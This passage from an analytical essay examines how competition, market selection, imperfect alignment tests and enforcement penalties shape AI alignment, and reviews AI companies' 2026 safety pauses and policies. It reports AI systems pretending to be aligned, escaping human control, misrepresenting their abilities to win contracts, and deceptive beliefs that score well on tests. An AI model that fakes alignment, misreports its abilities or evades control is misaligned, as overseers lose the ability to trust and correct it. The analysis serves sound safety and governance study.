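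In intermediate cases, chance can decide the result. Lo and Zhao ran one version of the model in which larger human populations can restore more AI. They ran it 1,000 times with identical starting conditions but different random failures, and in 52% of the runs alignment reached the level humans needed within ten human generations. The failures helped by holding back the AI population while the human population grew.

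People could also punish unhelpful systems by restricting how much they are copied, but a severe punishment can backfire. Suppose that being aligned reduces a system's copies by 10%, pretending to be aligned reduces them by 15%, escaping human control reduces them by 20%, and judges are wrong 10% of the time. If the penalty is less than about 12% of a system's copies, unhelpful systems are still copied more than honest, compliant ones. If it is more than about 56%, pretenders are copied more than honest systems, because judges sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never punish good pretenders.

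Lo and Zhao build a recurring tax into the model, since *c* applies again in every normal cycle. This assumes Krueger's side of his argument with Greenblatt, so the model can't be used to test whether Krueger is right. It does indicate how low a recurring tax has to be. With perfect judgement and no self-repair, restoration alone sustains full alignment once *c* falls to 2%, the same as the chance of a failure.

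The model also gives only a vague idea of how long selection takes. If people stop distinguishing between systems, and full alignment carries a 5% disadvantage per AI cycle with 50 cycles per human generation, the ratio of fully aligned to unaligned systems falls to about 8% of its starting value within one human generation. In other simulations, where people still judged systems fairly well, the population typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to settle near the level that selection favoured, and this kind of competition might end before then.

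Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions rather than forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities in them. They also assume that the systems in a lineage decide independently whether to help. If all copies of a model made the same choice, mixing would give no protection, and the insurance argument would change. They also leave out something more important, which in my haulage example would be the owners.

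Companies such as Alder and Birch choose which models to copy, and they can change a policy much faster than a lineage can die out.

### What markets and tests select for

Experiments with real models are only beginning. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) created markets of 20 agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

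In one market, agents were fined 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, mistakes carried no fine, but agents paid one unit for each token, or piece of text, they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one whose prompt was reworded from that of one of the five most profitable survivors. They also ran a neutral version without money, in which they replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each version ten times.

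| Version | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for mistakes | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

No agent knew the rules of its market, received any feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned this. Agents that wrote out their working got more sums right but used more tokens, so charging for tokens removed them. Prompts that survived in the market with this charge included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of that market's ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

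The neutral version matters because rewording the prompts might have changed accuracy by itself. Accuracy rose in the neutral version, but ten runs were too few to rule out chance. One market ended significantly more accurate than the neutral version and the other significantly less accurate, so selection explains at least part of both changes.

Pilgrim and colleagues didn't assign a cost to alignment itself. Accuracy was costly only because it took tokens, and the market with token charges paid as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is more worrying for work that customers can't or don't check. There, a careful system earns the same as a careless one but costs more to run. The study covers only one model and one kind of task.

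Other experiments that Pilgrim and colleagues cite had mixed results. In one, agents that rewrote their own instructions while bidding for contracts learned to misrepresent their abilities, and won more contracts by doing so. In another, agents played a game about donating to each other, and the top half of each generation survived to the next. Under this rule, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell among those built on GPT-4o.

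Developers and regulators select too, when they use tests to decide which models to keep. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates this without any real AI models. Each imaginary model holds a set of beliefs. Each belief has a score on the alignment test and a true value to the world, and the two have a correlation of ρ. Models with better test scores leave more descendants, while true value has no direct effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. Before any selection, the expected fraction of deceptive beliefs is

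1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

which is 25% when the test is worthless and still about 10% when the correlation is 0.8.

In the simplest simulations, a worthless test left populations with about 35% deceptive beliefs, and a perfect test left none. The average test score was nearly the same in both cases, so nobody could have told the two populations apart by their scores alone.

Eicher then drew the beliefs from three clusters, one of which contained mostly harmful beliefs that score well. When this cluster supplied 10% of all beliefs, deceptive beliefs made up about 32% of the final population. Comparing the two figures probably exaggerates the effect of selection, because the 32% also includes deceptive beliefs from the other two clusters.

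Improving the test's correlation with true value reduced deception but also lowered average test scores. Eicher calls this economically destructive, which seems too strong because the scores measure only test performance, and a stricter test would naturally give lower scores. Changing the questions to target common deceptive beliefs slightly reduced true value. Only a combination of better detection, changing questions and random variation in the models raised true value and reduced deception while keeping scores level.

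Eicher's simulation imposes no penalty on aligned behaviour, so the harm comes entirely from imperfect tests. Eliminating the alignment tax would therefore not solve this problem.

### When competition helps the user

Competition can also work in people's favour, as it does when shops have to keep their customers. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, prove a result of this kind for a user, Alice, who takes advice from AI. Several providers offer her a model, and each provider would like her to act in a way that suits its own interests. None of the models needs to be well aligned with her. The main assumption is that her interests are close to some weighted average of the providers' interests. If *u* is Alice's utility and *U<sub>i</sub>* is provider *i*'s, there must be weights *w<sub>i</sub>*, none of them negative, and a constant *k* for which

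|Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *U<sub>i</sub>* + *k* − *u*| ≤ ε

whatever Alice does and whatever the facts turn out to be.

In one version, each provider commits to a model, and Alice evaluates them all and uses only the one that is best for her. Collina and colleagues prove that once no provider can gain by changing its model, Alice does at least as well as she would with a perfectly aligned model, minus 2ε. The proof runs roughly as follows:

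1. Suppose Alice does worse than this.
2. Any provider could then win her over by offering the perfectly aligned model.
3. If no provider wants to, each of them must be at least as happy with the present result as with the one the aligned model would bring.
4. The weighted average of their interests must then favour the present result too.
5. But that average is almost the same as Alice's own interests, which favour the aligned model by more than 2ε. This is a contradiction, so the supposition was false.

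Their example is a doctor who consults AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model's objective includes the patient's recovery but is biased towards its sponsor's drug. If every manufacturer takes part, the biases cancel out when averaged.

Biases that the providers share don't cancel out. Suppose there are three companies, and each values a prescription for its own drug at 0.3 on top of the patient's health. Averaged across the companies, each drug gets the same bonus of 0.1, so no brand has an advantage. But prescribing no drug gets no bonus, even when it's the best treatment. With the best choice of constant, ε is 0.05, so the theorem allows the patient to end up 0.1 worse off than with a perfectly aligned adviser. If every AI company wanted people to spend more time with its product, or every AI was better at raising profit than at helping customers, adding more companies or AIs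 with the same bias wouldn't bring the average closer to what users want.

Collina and colleagues also tested how often an average is closer to a person's views than any single model. They took a prompt describing certain ethical views, had a language model reword it 100 times, and compared the resulting judgements on 1,000 ethical scenarios. The best weighted average matched the original substantially better than any single version. They found the same pattern with film ratings and human answers to opinion polls. This supports the assumption that an average can be close to a user's interests, at least where the models' errors differ.

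In the theorem, alignment has no cost. A provider can offer the perfectly aligned model as easily as any other, and its only reason not to is that it wants Alice to do something else. With costs like those of the two firms at the start of this section, a provider might also refuse because the aligned model is too expensive to run. The theorem also assumes that Alice can evaluate every model accurately, whereas in the market with token charges, customers paid for wrong answers.

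Her protection comes from being able to choose between providers, and the driver whom Birch dismissed has no business to take elsewhere.

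## Rules and agreements as a substitute for a zero tax

A majority can stop a minority without copying its methods. Christiano says this about people who gamble with catastrophe, but it applies to any rival whose methods the majority would rather not use. If 99 haulage firms maintain their brakes and one hides faults in its own, the 99 can ask for inspections instead of hiding faults too.

Rules of this kind change how good an aligned system has to be. A tax that applies to everyone creates no growth gap, however large it is. If the law makes every firm wait a day while a person approves each quote, Alder loses no customers to Birch by waiting. But a rule with exceptions only delays the danger, because anyone it doesn't bind can still outgrow the rest. Suppose it binds groups with 90% of all influence and lowers their growth rate by 0.1 a year, while everyone else grows at the old rate. The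 other 10% catches up after about 22 years.

### Agreement and constraint

In his talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith separates two problems that he thinks people too often conflate. In the first, competition leaves everyone worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries that fear each other both build huge arsenals, though each would rather have a small one and spend the savings on something else. They could avoid this waste by foreseeing it and making commitments that the other side can believe. This is hard, but neither country wants the waste, and Carlsmith thinks better technology might make such commitments easier.

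In the second problem, competition favours one side's values even when nothing is wasted. That side has no reason to sign an agreement, because it would give up its advantage and get nothing in return. Locusts are the extreme case, and Carlsmith says that making concessions to them is like cooperating with a program that always defects. Other actors can only prevent locusts from arising or keep them too small to matter.

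Alder and Birch could have both problems at once. If both would rather let their drivers sleep, and each runs its lorries at night only because the other does, both will welcome a ban on night driving. But Birch won't welcome brake inspections, because it wins contracts by hiding faults. The race to build AI also combines the two problems. Two developers who fear losing control of their systems would gain from slowing down together, but a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary would see no gain, and an AI that had already escaped would have no reason to join them.

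Carlsmith says that strong constraint frightens him. It could mean banning the creation of certain kinds of agent, or enforcing limits on growth, reproduction, new technology and military power. It reminds him of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that they would overthrow him. He warns that advocates of control tend to picture their favourite version of it and may get a totalitarian one instead. A milder failure would resemble the old guilds and monopolies, which did their work badly and kept everyone else out.

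Carlsmith also doubts that suppressing competition would work. Selection happens at many levels, including within the controlling body, where people who come to want power for its own sake may have an edge over colleagues who want it for a purpose. The controllers would have to guard against this drift without stopping all change in the world. A civilisation that had suppressed competition could also lose to an alien one that hadn't, although Carlsmith guesses that life is too rare for this to come up.

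He still concludes that the best futures would need considerable constraint, at least on locust-like values. People may already want similar controls for other reasons, such as stopping the spread of recipes for civilisation-ending weapons. How much control is worth having depends on how bad unrestrained competition would be, and he isn't certain of that either. Any actor that can build starships must be very intelligent, and such minds might usually be conscious and their world varied and interesting. But he thinks the bleak possibility is likely enough that nobody should simply let competition run.

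### How large a penalty has to be

Most rules about AI would be far more ordinary than these, and simple arithmetic gives the tax they can support. Let *c* be the extra cost of keeping an aligned system, *p* the chance that someone detects an actor who drops it, and *F* the penalty. An actor who cares only about the expected result keeps the system if

*c* ≤ *pF*

If alignment costs a developer 10 and half of all violations are detected, the penalty must be at least 20 to deter them. If researchers reduce the cost to 2, a penalty of 4 is enough. Technical work and enforcement can therefore partly replace each other.

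Inspectors may also punish honest actors by mistake. If this happens with probability *q*, honest actors face an expected penalty too, and the condition becomes *c* ≤ (*p* − *q*)*F*. With *q* at one in ten, the minimum penalty in the example rises from 20 to 25.

Early detection helps a great deal because inspectors can then take away the whole saving. If they stop a training run before it produces a model, for example, the offender loses *c* as well as *F*, so the condition is *c* ≤ *p*(*c* + *F*).

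| Chance of detection | Penalty needed for a cost of 10 if the offender keeps the saving | if inspectors can take the saving away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 10% | 100 | 90 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 990 |

An authority can't take more from an offender than the offender has. If a company is worth 100 and inspectors catch one offence in ten, the expected fine is at most 10, so fines can't make the company accept a cost above 10. This limit is serious when the prize is large. A developer might think that skipping its safety work would raise its chance of winning something worth 1,000 by 10 percentage points. Its expected gain is then 100, and with a 50% chance of detection, only a penalty of at least 200 would deter it. If it owns less than that, the authority has to stop the unsafe development instead of punishing it afterwards. Fines may not deter an escaped AI at all,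 since it may own nothing that a court could seize.

Enforcement gets harder as the number of actors grows. Inspectors who can examine five developers a year will check half of them if there are ten but only a tenth if there are fifty, which raises the penalty needed to deter violations from 20 to 100. Secrecy also lowers the chance of detection. Rival states are hard to penalize because no court can fine them. Other states can restrict trade or refuse to sell them chips, but the rivals can retaliate.

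Some agreements can hold without a fine because a member caught cheating loses the others' cooperation. Suppose five developers are each considering a pause for safety work. A developer loses 10 by pausing, but makes the world safer by an amount worth 3 to each of the five. A developer that pauses alone ends up 7 worse off. If all five pause, each gains 15 and loses 10, so each is 5 better off. A developer that secretly carries on while the other four pause gains 12. But if the others would all resume as soon as they caught it, its expected gain is only 12 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of detection. Complying is therefore better if *p* is above about 58%. The agreement also needs at least four members, because with three, each would gain only 9 and lose 10.

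This works only for the first of Carlsmith's two problems. The threat to resume means nothing to a developer who wants the race.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic changed its promises in February 2026 because of what its rivals might do. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's earlier policies set out the safeguards each capability level would require and included a commitment to pause. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this approach with plans for the company itself and more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone. The company called the change a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its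 ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

An appendix describes two cases in which Anthropic would still delay its most capable models. If it had a clear lead, it would delay until it no longer believed the lead was significant. If there were strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model could argue convincingly that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, Anthropic would delay until it could match them. If a competitor merely finds a better safeguard that is no more expensive, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay. The appendix contains no promise to delay in a close race against even one careless rival, which is the case where an alignment tax does the most damage. Anthropic kept an appendix on competitors in version 3.4, which took effect in July.

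People disagreed about how firm the old promise had been. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the change wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might if other developers made no similar commitments. A commenter replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Either way, the only penalty for dropping the promise was a loss of trust. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

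The revision is good evidence that Anthropic would not promise in advance to make an open-ended sacrifice alone. It is much weaker evidence of how much Anthropic would actually sacrifice. The company's stated reason was that a lone pause could make the world less safe, and someone willing to make any sacrifice could still believe that.

Both leading companies did slow down later in the year. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November, OpenAI's leaders wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said that it had also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. A security incident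 involving one of OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already raised concerns. OpenAI therefore had its own reasons to fix its security, whatever its competitors did, so the pause doesn't show how much it would give up purely for everyone else's safety.

Anthropic says that no incident prompted its own delay. As The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports, the company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It would wait longer if its safety work was not good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models and used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller-scale research continued during the halt, which UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*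 (2026) notes would make up some of the lost time.

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the delay was at least six weeks, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer's influence doubled every year, a six-week delay would reduce it by about 8% relative to its rivals. A developer that lost six weeks every year would have half its initial relative influence after about nine years. Anthropic has accepted one such delay, but that doesn't show that it would accept one every year.

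Anthropic's waiting period is more revealing. The company now keeps each new frontier model out of research on improving future models for 14 days, but Amodei wants the law to make all developers wait 60 to 90 days, so the company's own wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long. Some of this difference may be caution about a new procedure, since Amodei said the period might grow. But it is also what one would expect from a company that is willing to accept a short delay alone and a longer one if its rivals accept it too.

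Not all rivals slowed down with them. Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves continued to release advanced models after calling for a slower pace, according to a *Washington Post* report relayed in early November by The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

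Caution can also bring commercial benefits, which makes it harder to estimate how much a company loses by being cautious. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. He also describes how good practices spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. To the extent that this works, caution attracts good staff, which offsets some of the loss. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi worries that candidates may name a practice just to show that they would fit in.

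Anthropic had also gone public 11 days before it announced the delay, in what UA.News describes as the largest such offering in history. A newly listed company has reasons to look responsible. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors apparently didn't regard the delay as a disaster, though many other things affect one morning's price.

### Making the promises enforceable

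Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. The first is for each frontier company to give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, as bank supervisors have in some countries. Anthropic committed to this step alone. The second is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. The third is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible.

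The first step takes fewer resources than the others, and it raises the chance of detection. It could make some agreements hold without fines, as with the five developers. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes Anthropic as expecting to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected* reports that Anthropic's researchers had already asked in June for a way to check that everyone kept to such a slowdown. If the promise is sincere, verification matters more than punishment, but nobody can test its sincerity until rivals offer to stop.

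OpenAI made the same commitment to evaluators, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September, recommended similar steps for the whole industry. A voluntary accord can raise the chance that others notice a broken promise, but it adds no penalty beyond embarrassment. thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in but finds the access disappointing so far, because it falls short of the full employee-like access they promised. The companies have trade secrets to protect, and the process is expensive and annoying.

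Evaluators also need something to measure. OpenAI proposes thresholds based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and on other tests. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested shared measures of this kind a week earlier, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). But he acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently, as UA.News notes, so two companies could disagree about whether either had crossed a threshold.

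Competition law may discourage companies from agreeing at all, because rivals who jointly decide to produce less usually look like a cartel. The Lawfare article argues that uncertainty about the law discourages cooperation on safety. Amodei thinks some useful forms of coordination would need government support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September that companies could start without an exemption or new legislation, and that pacing would be "well worth this cost", according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. By November OpenAI was citing the cost of its pause as a reason for common standards. These positions are compatible, since a company can bear a cost for a few weeks and still want its competitors to share it.

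Amodei went further in November and proposed principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it. They would also have to accept audits and embedded evaluators, and observe the waiting period. Under his preferred version of the last principle, the law would forbid them to train or deploy a model above a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. Stopping a training run is the kind of early enforcement that needs the smallest fines. UA.News points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't explain what role the government would play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

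A law can impose a duty on companies without burdening them in practice. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's existing frontier AI law, SB 53, separate from its own policy. thezvi takes this as a sign that a company will, if necessary, prepare one document for the law and another "for real". He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. In the formula, such a company keeps *p* close to zero, so even a very large penalty has little effect.

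Rules can also help whoever writes them. A fixed compliance cost that a market leader hardly notices could drive out a small competitor. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators. The economist Alex Tabarrok finds this accusation unconvincing, according to UA.News, because capture usually happens over years and in private, whereas people are debating AI rules in public. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off, which is a practical form of Carlsmith's worry about control.

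The hardest enforcement problem is between states. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on chip exports. Freedom Bunker reports his view that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers never slowed down, that lead would cover four to eight six-week delays. American rules could therefore support a one-time tax of several months, but a recurring tax would use up the lead.

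Neither government seemed eager to support the slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected it on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", while the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI. If both governments think mostly about beating each other, they are closer to the second of Carlsmith's problems than the first. They might still both fear losing control of AI. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI hopes international standards could solve this kind of collective action problem.

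These rules all concern public safety and how developers treat each other, and they might do little for a driver replaced by an AI manager. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt recommends rules that address this problem more directly. Developers would have to give third parties enough access to adapt their models, so that companies could compete to align AI with particular users. Each person could have an AI representative to help manage money, plan political action and protect voting and shareholder rights. He also favours frequent, open releases, so that the public's systems don't fall far behind those companies keep for themselves. This conflicts with one of Anthropic's precautions, because a company that stops releasing models but still uses them internally widens that gap.

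### Whether competitiveness belongs in the definition

Some people would include competitiveness in the meaning of "solved" because a solution protects people only if it is used. They can cite Anthropic's revised policy, in which a company that worries openly about catastrophe declined to promise safeguards that would hold whatever its rivals did. Less worried companies would presumably promise less. They can also argue that governments can raise the chance of detecting violations or the penalty for them, but only technical researchers can make an aligned system cheaper to build and run. If researchers declared the problem solved once a loyal but slow system existed, they would leave governments to enforce a very large tax.

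On the opposing view, competitiveness is a matter of governance, separate from intent alignment. Suppose an enforceable treaty requires every developer to use a method with a 5% tax, and then one state withdraws. If "solved" includes competitiveness, intent alignment might become unsolved overnight, even though every system is as aligned as before. That would be like saying engineers had failed to invent good brakes because someone refused to maintain them.

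No technical method can guarantee parity with every ruthless rival, since some rivals win by doing things that the principals refuse to do. Carlsmith adds that competitiveness depends on the environment. A shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land, so there may be no system that is as competitive as every rival in every setting. OpenAI's leaders argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, and they want limits for that reason too. If they are right, rules would be needed even if the tax were zero.

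The case for including competitiveness is convincing for disadvantages that a better method could remove, such as slow answers or expensive monitoring. It is much weaker for disadvantages that come from the principals' scruples, because a method that removed those would no longer do what the principals want. Someone who claims to have solved intent alignment could avoid much of the dispute by stating the tax along with the claim. A method that adds 5% to costs might be adequate in a market where the expected penalty for dropping it is 6%, but inadequate where the expected penalty is 1%.

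People who rely on governance to solve the competitiveness problem have to explain who will detect violations and penalize them. At the end of 2026, Amodei was still asking Congress to create an authority that could do both.
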